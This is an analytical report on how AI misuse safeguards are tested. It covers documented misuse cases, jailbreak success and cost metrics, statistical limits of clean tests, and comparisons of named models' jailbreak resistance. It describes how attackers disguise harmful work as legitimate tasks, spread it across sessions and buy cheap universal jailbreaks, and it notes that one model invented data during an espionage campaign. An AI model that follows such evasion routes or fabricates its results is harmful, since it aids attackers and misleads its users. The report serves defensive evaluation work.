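| Users choose inputs to defeat the safeguard | 2 | Their requests differ from the test on purpose |
| Attempts are cheap | 3 | A failure that is rare per request becomes likely per attacker |
| Attackers can share successes | 2 | After release, harmful requests shift towards the forms that work |
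| One success can cause severe or irreversible harm | 3 | Even one failure may be too many |
| Harmful requests look legitimate | 1 | Test writers count only the requests they recognise as harmful |
| Little else stands between the answer and the harm | 3 | Nothing later makes up for the failure |

Requests that look legitimate undermine premise 1 even if the developer's published figure remains accurate. The model may refuse 99.5% of the requests that test writers marked as harmful. But nobody would mark a request for a supplier's price as harmful, and a model that answers it has done what the developer wanted. Anthropic describes a user in Russia who was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers, and concealing their destination. The user asked Claude for mundane-looking price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. A longer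 list of harmful test requests would not have revealed this misuse.

No single condition defeats the argument. It stops holding when people can make the safeguard fail on purpose and the failure matters. People may spend weeks trying to make a spelling tutor swear, which meets the conditions about chosen inputs and shared successes, but swearing does little damage. Conversely, a model might contain very dangerous information that nobody is trying to extract.

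In that situation, expected harm depends on different quantities. It is roughly

A × P × d,

where A is the number of determined attackers, P is the chance that each of them gets a working bypass, and d is the average damage each then does. With 20 attackers and P = 63%, about 13 succeed. The service's total traffic does not appear in this formula. A million extra harmless conversations would make the overall share of harmful answers look better without changing the number of attackers who succeed. For the same reason, these successes are easy to miss in an average. If one attacker gets 50 dangerous answers from a service that handles a million requests a day, they make up 0.005% of that day's traffic.

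The obstacles between an AI's answer and harm vary greatly. A person with a correct laboratory protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An AI agent with network access that can run programs may carry out the harmful act itself, without a separate step at which a person could fail or lose interest.

### Documented misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, the model spent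 one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

The operators lied about who they were and divided the campaign into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic had trained the model extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and the model might well have got a good score on a test that used openly harmful requests. Refusals did not stop the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because it went on for so long, and then took ten days to map it, banning accounts as it found them.

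The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that didn't work, so the group had to check its claims. It relied mostly on open-source security tools that anyone can obtain. This fits a broader judgement in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which presents cases from the previous quarter. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and it continued to find that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and did "not gain novel offensive capability".

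This does not show that the uplift was small. Extra labour may help a state relatively little because it can hire more hackers, but a person working alone usually can't, so the labour of a team may give that person a new capability even if each technique is old. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

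The cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 support the same conclusion. The activist with the stolen keys took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including data on people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic judges that attacks like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an investigator's opinion rather than a controlled comparison. But because the opinion concerns its own models, Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the danger, apart from the credit it gets for catching the attackers.

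A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all of them, and the group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the group's purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. A high refusal rate gave little protection here, because the group could keep whatever it got from the requests that succeeded.

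The evidence about terrorists comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both of the group's factions have set up AI units, and Islamic State has trained Boko Haram commanders to get past safety filters. The interviewees described using six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks such as planning attacks and building more powerful explosives. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the former members reported using jailbreaks and several accounts, and that leaders restricted access to trusted, trained operators.

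Interviews can't establish exactly what the models answered or whether the answers were correct, and former fighters may misremember or exaggerate. The interviews are better evidence of what the group was trying to do. An organisation that trains its members to defeat safeguards doesn't send typical requests, and once trained, its members need no talent for jailbreaking. The uses the former fighters described involved conventional weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some said they were unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological ones.

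Such users are also hard to pick out by looking for unusual activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (r = 0.28). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 attack techniques. It differed in how it connected the techniques so that the model could carry out an attack largely on its own.

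These sources show that skilled and persistent adversarial users exist and that some of them get help they should not get, but they are not enough to estimate how many such users there are. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report are notable rather than typical. A company can also report only the misuse it has detected, so the data leave out undetected users, who may include the most careful ones.

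Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The safeguards are probably part of the reason. However, the public had been able to use Fable 5 only since June 2026, so attackers had had much less time with it than with the older models. A few months without detected cases is weaker evidence of safety than several years would be.

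### Where the argument still holds

Evidence from ordinary users is still the right evidence about accidental harm and about people in distress who ask about self-harm. A parent who asks about a child's medicine is not looking for a weak point in the safeguard, so premise 2 is reasonable and the average failure rate is the relevant number. Testing the system only with experts who spend days trying to break it would be misleading, because it could pass their tests and still give bad advice to people who ask plainly.

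Evidence from ordinary users also helps show how well a safeguard works against people who mean harm but make little effort. Some type an openly harmful request and give up when the model refuses. Anthropic observes, in discussing biology, that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A high refusal rate on plain requests shows that the safeguard stops such people, but only until they come across a published jailbreak that works.

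The argument is also strong when a model offers little uplift, because premise 3 then holds even against a skilled attacker. According to Anthropic, its tests of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that they were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Such a user would have gained little by jailbreaking them for that purpose. Anthropic still gave these models some safeguards, aimed mostly at novices who might try to reproduce known weapons, so anyone who claims that a model offers little uplift has to specify for which users.

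In a 2026 case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a highly dangerous form of bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. It does not claim that the researcher intended any harm. The filters limited the researcher to the help a weak model could give. A safety claim based on ordinary use is easier to defend for such a model.

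How much uplift a model offers also depends on what else people can use. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once anyone can download a model as capable as a hosted one, breaking the hosted model's safeguards gains an attacker almost nothing, and an ordinary-use argument for the hosted model becomes sounder. The world is no safer, because the attacker can use the downloaded model instead. The institute argues for strong safeguards on the most capable systems on the grounds that they delay this moment and give society time to prepare.

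More often, the argument weakens over time. Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance about biology that it gave for its 2025 models, because its current models can help with a range of complex research tasks and the evidence is now uncertain. If a developer published the same refusal rate for both generations, it would support a claim of safety much better for the earlier one.

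## How is resistance to bypass measured, and what does a clean test prove?

A refusal rate on plain requests does not show how hard a safeguard is to bypass deliberately. Testers have other measures for that, but a weak safeguard can still score well on any of them.

| Measure | What it records | How a weak safeguard can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a fixed set | Share of listed harmful requests that the system declines | The developer has trained it on similar requests |
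| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that get harmful help | Many feeble attacks outnumber a few that always work |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Time until a skilled tester finds one | The tester was unlucky or new to the system |
| Money to find one | Expected spending before the first success | The search was inefficient |
| Breadth across requests | Share of a domain's requests that one jailbreak unlocks | A jailbreak just below the cut-off counts for nothing |
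| Quality of the help | How close the answer comes to an unguarded model's | The grader misses useful answers |

### Rates, hours and dollars

An attack success rate is an average over attacks, so it can be low even when a few attacks always work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, avoids this problem by scoring each jailbreak separately. It uses 72 harmful requests in each of five domains and calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, which is 54. This creates a sharp cut-off. A jailbreak that works on 54 requests in a single domain counts as universal, but one that works on 53 in every domain, or 265 in total, does not.

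Expert hours are closer to the effort a real attack takes, but they depend heavily on luck. Suppose a tester has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work. If one search succeeds after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about two hours to about 275. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold rise in expert time between two systems. If each figure came from a single search of this kind, the true rise could be anything from almost none to more than a thousandfold. The 40-fold figure is therefore very rough, though the improvement is probably real, because a public technique broke the first system and the second required a new one.

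Hours from different years are also hard to compare. Davies points out that attackers become more sophisticated as defences improve, so seven hours of expert work in 2026 may be a stronger attack than seven hours in 2024.

One remedy is to use many testers and record more than the time of the first success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. For each tester, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards. The plot helps distinguish universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which a single figure for hours can't do. A tester who needs ten hours for the first answer and a few minutes for each of the next twenty has probably found a universal jailbreak, while one who needs an hour for every answer is probably relying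 on narrow ones.

Money is easier to compare across models. Timm and colleagues estimate it roughly as

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate.

The method assumes a thrifty attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker then tests the survivors on about 100 requests each and stops at the first reliable one. This assumption greatly affects the estimated cost. For one weakly protected model, skipping the first check would raise the cost from $393 to about $3,300. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings used, so the method is better for comparing models than for predicting how much an attacker would spend.

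The estimate counts only the price of queries, not the cost of replacing banned accounts, and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. For a model with no known universal jailbreak, the method gives a minimum cost that grows with the number of candidates tried, so a tester who searches twice as long without success can report twice the minimum even though the model is no stronger.

These figures matter little if the answers are useless. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Timm and colleagues check whether an answer is relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether it is correct. They argue that correctness is less of a concern with newer models, citing research in which jailbreaks stopped reducing answer quality as models became more capable. Their graders also ignore how an answer opens, so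 an apology followed by usable instructions counts as a successful bypass, while "Sure, here's how" followed by nothing usable counts as a failure.

### Why known attacks are an easy test

A fixed set of attacks usually contains ones that worked on older models. Developers can patch or train against those exact attacks, so a safeguard may score close to 100% on the set but fail on a slightly different version. For this reason, Timm and colleagues built new versions of published jailbreaks from the same underlying ideas, expecting exact copies to work poorly.

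An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker can respond to whatever the developer has fixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attackers and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They tested each defence on its own, so the result shows how misleading the original evaluations were, but not how well several safeguards work together in a commercial product.

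Researchers had already learned this lesson with image recognition. From about 2013, they studied small changes to a picture that make a program misidentify it. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke the defences they published. Nasr and colleagues think language models are now tested worse in this respect than image models were a decade ago.

People disagree about how strong the test attacker should be. Nasr and colleagues follow the custom in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. On this view, a defence that can be broken by a day's computing on a cluster of processors isn't secure. Clymer and colleagues instead measure the attacker's effort, because a delay of several weeks may make a novice give up.

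For comparing today's safeguards, measuring how much effort a bypass takes is more useful than checking whether one is possible. If every safeguard can eventually be bypassed, checking only whether a bypass is possible gives them all the same result. The effort measured should be that of the most skilled likely attacker, because a novice can copy a published jailbreak.

Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned after an update. Failing one is also informative. Timm and colleagues say that a system that fails their test, which consists of attacks written in advance, lacks protections that other companies already use. They do not claim that a system that passes is secure.

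### No successes in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none of them works. Let p be the share of attacks in the whole pool that would work. The chance of drawing 1,000 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^1,000.

The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05 gives p = 0.3%. For n attempts without a success, the bound is approximately

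3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% refers to the method: if 0.3% or more of the pool worked, a tester would see a clean result like this at most 5% of the time.

Even a 0.3% share can mean many working attacks when the pool is large. Timm and colleagues combined 67 basic techniques into more than 100 million possible attacks and drew 1,000 of them. In a pool of 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000, so a clean result on 1,000 attempts is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 working attacks. A clean result on 10,000 attempts would still leave room for about 30,000. If only one attack in the pool worked, a tester would have to try 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

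Many of those 300,000 attacks would probably be minor variations that exploit the same weaknesses, and one fix might stop thousands of them. But an attacker needs only one, and someone drawing at random from a pool in which 0.3% work would find one after about 333 attempts on average.

The rule also works for hours of testing. If skilled testers spend 75 hours on a system and find no universal jailbreak, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as 3 in 75 hours, or one every 25 hours, so the test can't rule out that the same testers would break the system, on average, in less than a working week. To show with the same confidence that the average time to a jailbreak is above 1,000 hours, they would need about 3,000 hours without a success. Here too, the calculation assumes a constant chance of success per hour, but real testers learn as they go and may run out of ideas.

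In the FAR.AI test, each draw is one jailbreak tried on many requests. A clean result means that no jailbreak reached the 75% cut-off for success, so the model may still have given some harmful answers.

### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies only to the pool of attacks the tester sampled from. Timm and colleagues wrote all their attacks in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because each one requires a long and expensive search. They also tested models only in ordinary chat, not as agents. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on how often an adaptive attack or an attack on an agent would succeed. This gap matters most for the best-protected systems because, according to Timm and colleagues, attacks written in advance tend to stop making progress against them, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective.

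Attackers don't have to draw at random, even from the same pool. Timm and colleagues asked one experienced red-teamer to assemble 500 attacks by hand from the same basic techniques. Against two weakly protected models, these were universal jailbreaks about 12 and 26 times as often as randomly drawn attacks. A skilled attacker can therefore find more jailbreaks in fewer attempts than random sampling would, and the rule of three applies only to random samples.

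### When the grader is wrong

Testers usually have another model grade the answers, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. The grader sometimes counts a failed attack as a success or misses a real success, and both mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Timm and colleagues compared the grader's labels with human labels on 600 answers and found that it had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. At that rate, a system that resisted all of 1,000 attacks would appear to have failed about 23 times, so a reported attack success rate of 2% could consist entirely of grading errors.

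The grader also missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it misses them evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, too low to count as universal.

The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the same grader confirmed universal jailbreaks for biology in one older model. It may mostly miss borderline answers. Still, a clean result in biology is weaker evidence than one in cyberattack, where the grader missed only 11.4%. Timm and colleagues say that the misses do not change their overall conclusions. That is reasonable for comparing a model with dozens of universal jailbreaks to one with none, but less so for treating the zero itself as evidence of safety.

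In their human check, people read 200 randomly chosen answers from two of the better protected models and, after a second look at the disputed ones, found no successful bypasses. Grading errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the clean results for models of this kind. By the rule of three, however, up to 1.5% of the full set of answers could still have been harmful. The grader's miss rate on these models is also unknown, because the sample contained no successful bypasses for it to miss.

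### Testing by machine

Despite these limits, the case for automated testing at scale is strong. In the first stage of the FAR.AI test, a program tries 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests, or 60,000 attempts per model. If each attempt took five minutes, a person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The program can also run the same test on every new version and on every company's models.

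Automated testing can also show where a model is weak, even if it underestimates how weak. In the two susceptible models, random attacks and the expert's attacks succeeded most in nearly the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). This result comes from only ten combinations of model and domain, but it suggests that developers can use a simple random search to decide where to send their human testers. Developers also have little excuse for leaving open a weakness that a simple program can find, because they could have found it too.

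Automated testing is limited mainly because a program tries only the kinds of attack that somebody has built into it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that expert humans still routinely found attacks where automated methods failed. In a competition they ran, more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Some automated methods are also very slow, and one well-known method makes about 256,000 queries to produce a single short attack. Better models may have strengthened automated attackers since then, but a developer that relies only on these attackers is assuming that they have caught up with people.

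Automated tests can also lose their value if the developer trains the model on them, because the model may learn to resist the testing program's attacks without becoming more resistant to anyone else's. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to leave the red team's attacks out of training, except when they patch a jailbreak as they would after release.

### What a report has to state

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to:

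1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful help, those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence from red teaming, fixed sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or check some of it.
4. Plan regular new tests, since people will develop new jailbreaks after release.
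5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasons with outsiders.

The order is important because a developer that writes the requirement down first can't easily adjust it to fit the result. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find might be acceptable if the requirement is to stop casual users, but not if it is to stop a determined group. However, the institute leaves the requirement to the developer, so a company could follow all five steps and still set the requirement too low.

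To interpret the evidence from the third step, a reader needs to know the conditions of the test. A report should state at least:

- the testers' skill, and what they stood to gain or lose from a success;
- the hours and money they had;
- what they knew about the safeguards, and whether anyone told them when an answer was good enough;
- whether the system could ban their accounts;
- which version they tested, with which settings, and how it differs from the one on sale;
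- how they graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong in each direction;
- how many harmless requests the same safeguards blocked.

A test report should describe the testers' incentives, because testers who don't try hard also produce clean results. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them a bonus for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. They define a novice attacker as someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. A red team representing such attackers should have at least the same resources, including the means to buy jailbreaks on the black market.

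Account bans are hard to include in a jailbreak test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester needs ten hours to find a jailbreak, would have been banned four times, and could replace each account in three hours, the total is 22 hours (10 + 4 × 3). Unless a report explains how it counted bans, readers can't tell whether "ten hours" includes them.

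The tested version can differ from the deployed one, as long as the differences make the attacker's job easier. For example, if a developer turns off one of its filters for the test and the testers still fail, the full system is probably at least as strong. In the public challenge for Anthropic's filters, however, the tested version may have been harder to defeat than the deployed one. Settings also matter because, as Timm and colleagues note, models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions as close as possible to the deployed one, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards.

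One test result per model is often not enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that companies report how often they block harmless requests. Otherwise, a company could get an excellent result by blocking almost everything.

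Public reports often leave out test conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders rarely learn exactly how a company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts to develop a proposed reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. But the GovAI report finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies.

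Even a complete, accurate report can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their models and filters and users change how they behave. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, a clean test result would expire as soon as the developer loosened the tested filter, even if nobody had yet found a jailbreak for the new version.

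## How strong and how consistent are current safeguards?

Expert testers still break the safeguards of leading AI models, often within hours, but the best-protected models now resist large collections of simpler attacks that work on their competitors. How well a model resists depends on the subject of the request, the company, the version, and whether the model is answering questions or acting as an agent.

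### What expert testers have found

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested. It also measured a 40-fold rise in the expert effort needed to break safeguards, but that figure came from two systems tested on biological misuse, which it describes as one of the most heavily defended subjects. The rise therefore shows progress in the best safeguards rather than in typical ones.

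In 2026, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

OpenAI then strengthened its filters for GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, and the institute tested them in several rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before the launch, but the institute expects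 further testing to find similar ones.

An outsider would probably have needed longer. The institute's testers could read the policy's exact wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for misuse, and they could see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. Even so, the results are disappointing for anyone who hoped the 40-fold improvement would continue. They do not prove that progress stopped, because the earlier tests covered biology and the testers have improved too.

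OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100, a common AI processor. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use its tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched on, the success rate was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was 0%.

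The fall from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the filters work, because OpenAI had not yet adapted them to this jailbreak. The fall to 0% is much weaker evidence, since a developer can usually stop an attack it has already studied. Four private red-teaming organisations also spent over a month testing the system, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found. This work made the safeguards stronger, but the institute's experience suggests that there were still universal jailbreaks left to find.

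### FAR.AI's comparison of leading models

The institute rarely names the systems it compares. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the best public evidence on how companies differ, because Timm and colleagues named the models they tested and ran the same attacks on models from four companies. In the week of 29 June 2026, they tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. Two weeks later, they tested three newer models: Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 family.

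Each model faced the 1,000 random attacks and the 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The attacks carried 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful aim. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave.

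To save money, Timm and colleagues screened attacks with two smaller tests before trying the remaining ones on all 72 requests in a domain, where an attack had to meet a 75% threshold to count as a universal jailbreak. The smaller tests probably removed few good attacks by chance. The first required success on at least four of eight requests, and an attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time.

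The table gives the results for each company's newest model. Its last column comes from a separate test in which Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Plain requests answered at least once, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
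| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360 plain requests, even when the user asked ten times. A developer could use either result to argue that the model is safe in ordinary use, but these results don't show how much the two models differ under attack. In attack tests, 249 universal jailbreaks worked against Gemini and none worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

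The models did not keep refusing harmful requests once somebody had disguised them, even though they could recognise the danger in the plain versions. When Timm and colleagues asked the models to label the plain requests as harmful or harmless, Gemini labelled each of the 360 harmful or blocked it, and Grok 4.5 did the same for 359.

The difference between the two weaker models is too large to be due to chance. Random attacks produced a universal jailbreak 6.3% of the time on Grok 4.5 (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 8.0%) and 1.8% of the time on Gemini (1.1% to 2.8%). Expert-guided attacks produced one 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time on Gemini.

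### What the prices mean

The average costs of $58 and $278 are the total spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found that were universal in at least one of the five domains. An attacker usually cares about one domain and needs only one jailbreak, so the estimates for a thrifty attacker, which also correct for near-duplicates, are more useful. Outside biology, a first jailbreak costs an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

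FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyberattack domain at $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for a first jailbreak. The $24 figure is an average over many successes, so $206 is a better guide to what a single attacker would pay. The announcement also reports that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which no attack on Grok 4.5 reached the threshold in biology. These differences matter little for the main conclusion, because almost any attacker can afford $206.

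The $14,000 for the two stronger models is the minimum that the method gives every combination of model and domain where a search finds no universal jailbreak. It therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, and tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the model in the week of 13 July. The UK institute had found one in every round of testing in the weeks before the model's release on 9 July. OpenAI's fixes in between may explain part of the difference. But the institute's testers could also adapt their attacks to the safeguard, had inside information about it, and attacked the model as an agent, none of which was true of FAR.AI's test. Both results are credible. GPT-5.6 Sol resists prewritten attacks, but experts who study it can still break it.

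### Differences between subjects

The same model can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other subjects. That 30-fold gap is almost as large as the rise between the institute's two systems.

FAR.AI's data help explain such gaps. When Timm and colleagues sent the plain requests, they recorded how often the company's system rejected one before the model wrote anything. The table averages the results for the open and the technical requests. The dollar figures are the estimated costs of finding a first universal jailbreak, where the random search found one.

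| Subject | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% ($307) | 39% ($102) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% ($393) | 6% ($136) |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% ($316) | 0% ($164) |
| Cyberattack | 100% | 88% | 0% ($581) | 0% ($206) |

All four companies block most biological requests at the outset, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of their models. Google and xAI block almost no requests about explosives or cyberattacks, and a jailbreak in those domains costs at most a few hundred dollars, except in one case where it costs slightly more. The biology safeguards may be a little weaker than these results suggest, because FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the successful attacks in that domain. However, the institute's tests also suggest that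 safeguards are stronger in biology.

Resistance to attack depends on more than how many requests a system filters out before they reach the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected only 1% of the chemical requests at that stage, yet no attack on chemistry reached the threshold, so the model's own refusals or later filters must have stopped them. Grok 4.5's system rejected 39% of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still the easiest domain to break. A filter that covers only part of a subject may do little to hinder an attacker.

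OpenAI's own results also vary by subject. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material but only 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, so it missed almost four times as large a share of the cyber material.

Safeguards are stronger for biology than for cyberattacks partly because companies have invested more in them. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend. A filter that blocks detailed questions about modifying a virus inconveniences a small number of researchers, while one that blocks questions about software vulnerabilities inconveniences every security team. Cyberattacks may therefore remain harder to guard against even if companies spend the same amount on them.

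### Differences between versions

A new version can be stronger on one subject and weaker on others. The expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and random attacks found more universal jailbreaks on it overall. A company that announced only the biology result would be accurate but misleading, because the update left the model easier to break in general.

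OpenAI's filters and models have improved at different times. Without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, and its rate of safe answers to severe biological requests was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.8%. But OpenAI says the complete system blocks roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. These changes would hardly have shown up in a test of ordinary use. When OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with the new model, it predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5.

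Protection also differs within the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI added new classifiers that read internal activations to the two larger models, Sol and Terra, but not to the smallest, Luna. This is reasonable if Luna can do less harm, but test results for Sol may not apply to Luna.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needs the stronger resistance because it is the first model that OpenAI places at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework.

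OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives similar results for plain biological requests, again for the model without its filters:

| Requests | Desired result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answer | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe answer | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

On severe requests, the failure rate fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. As a side effect, refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which is still low.

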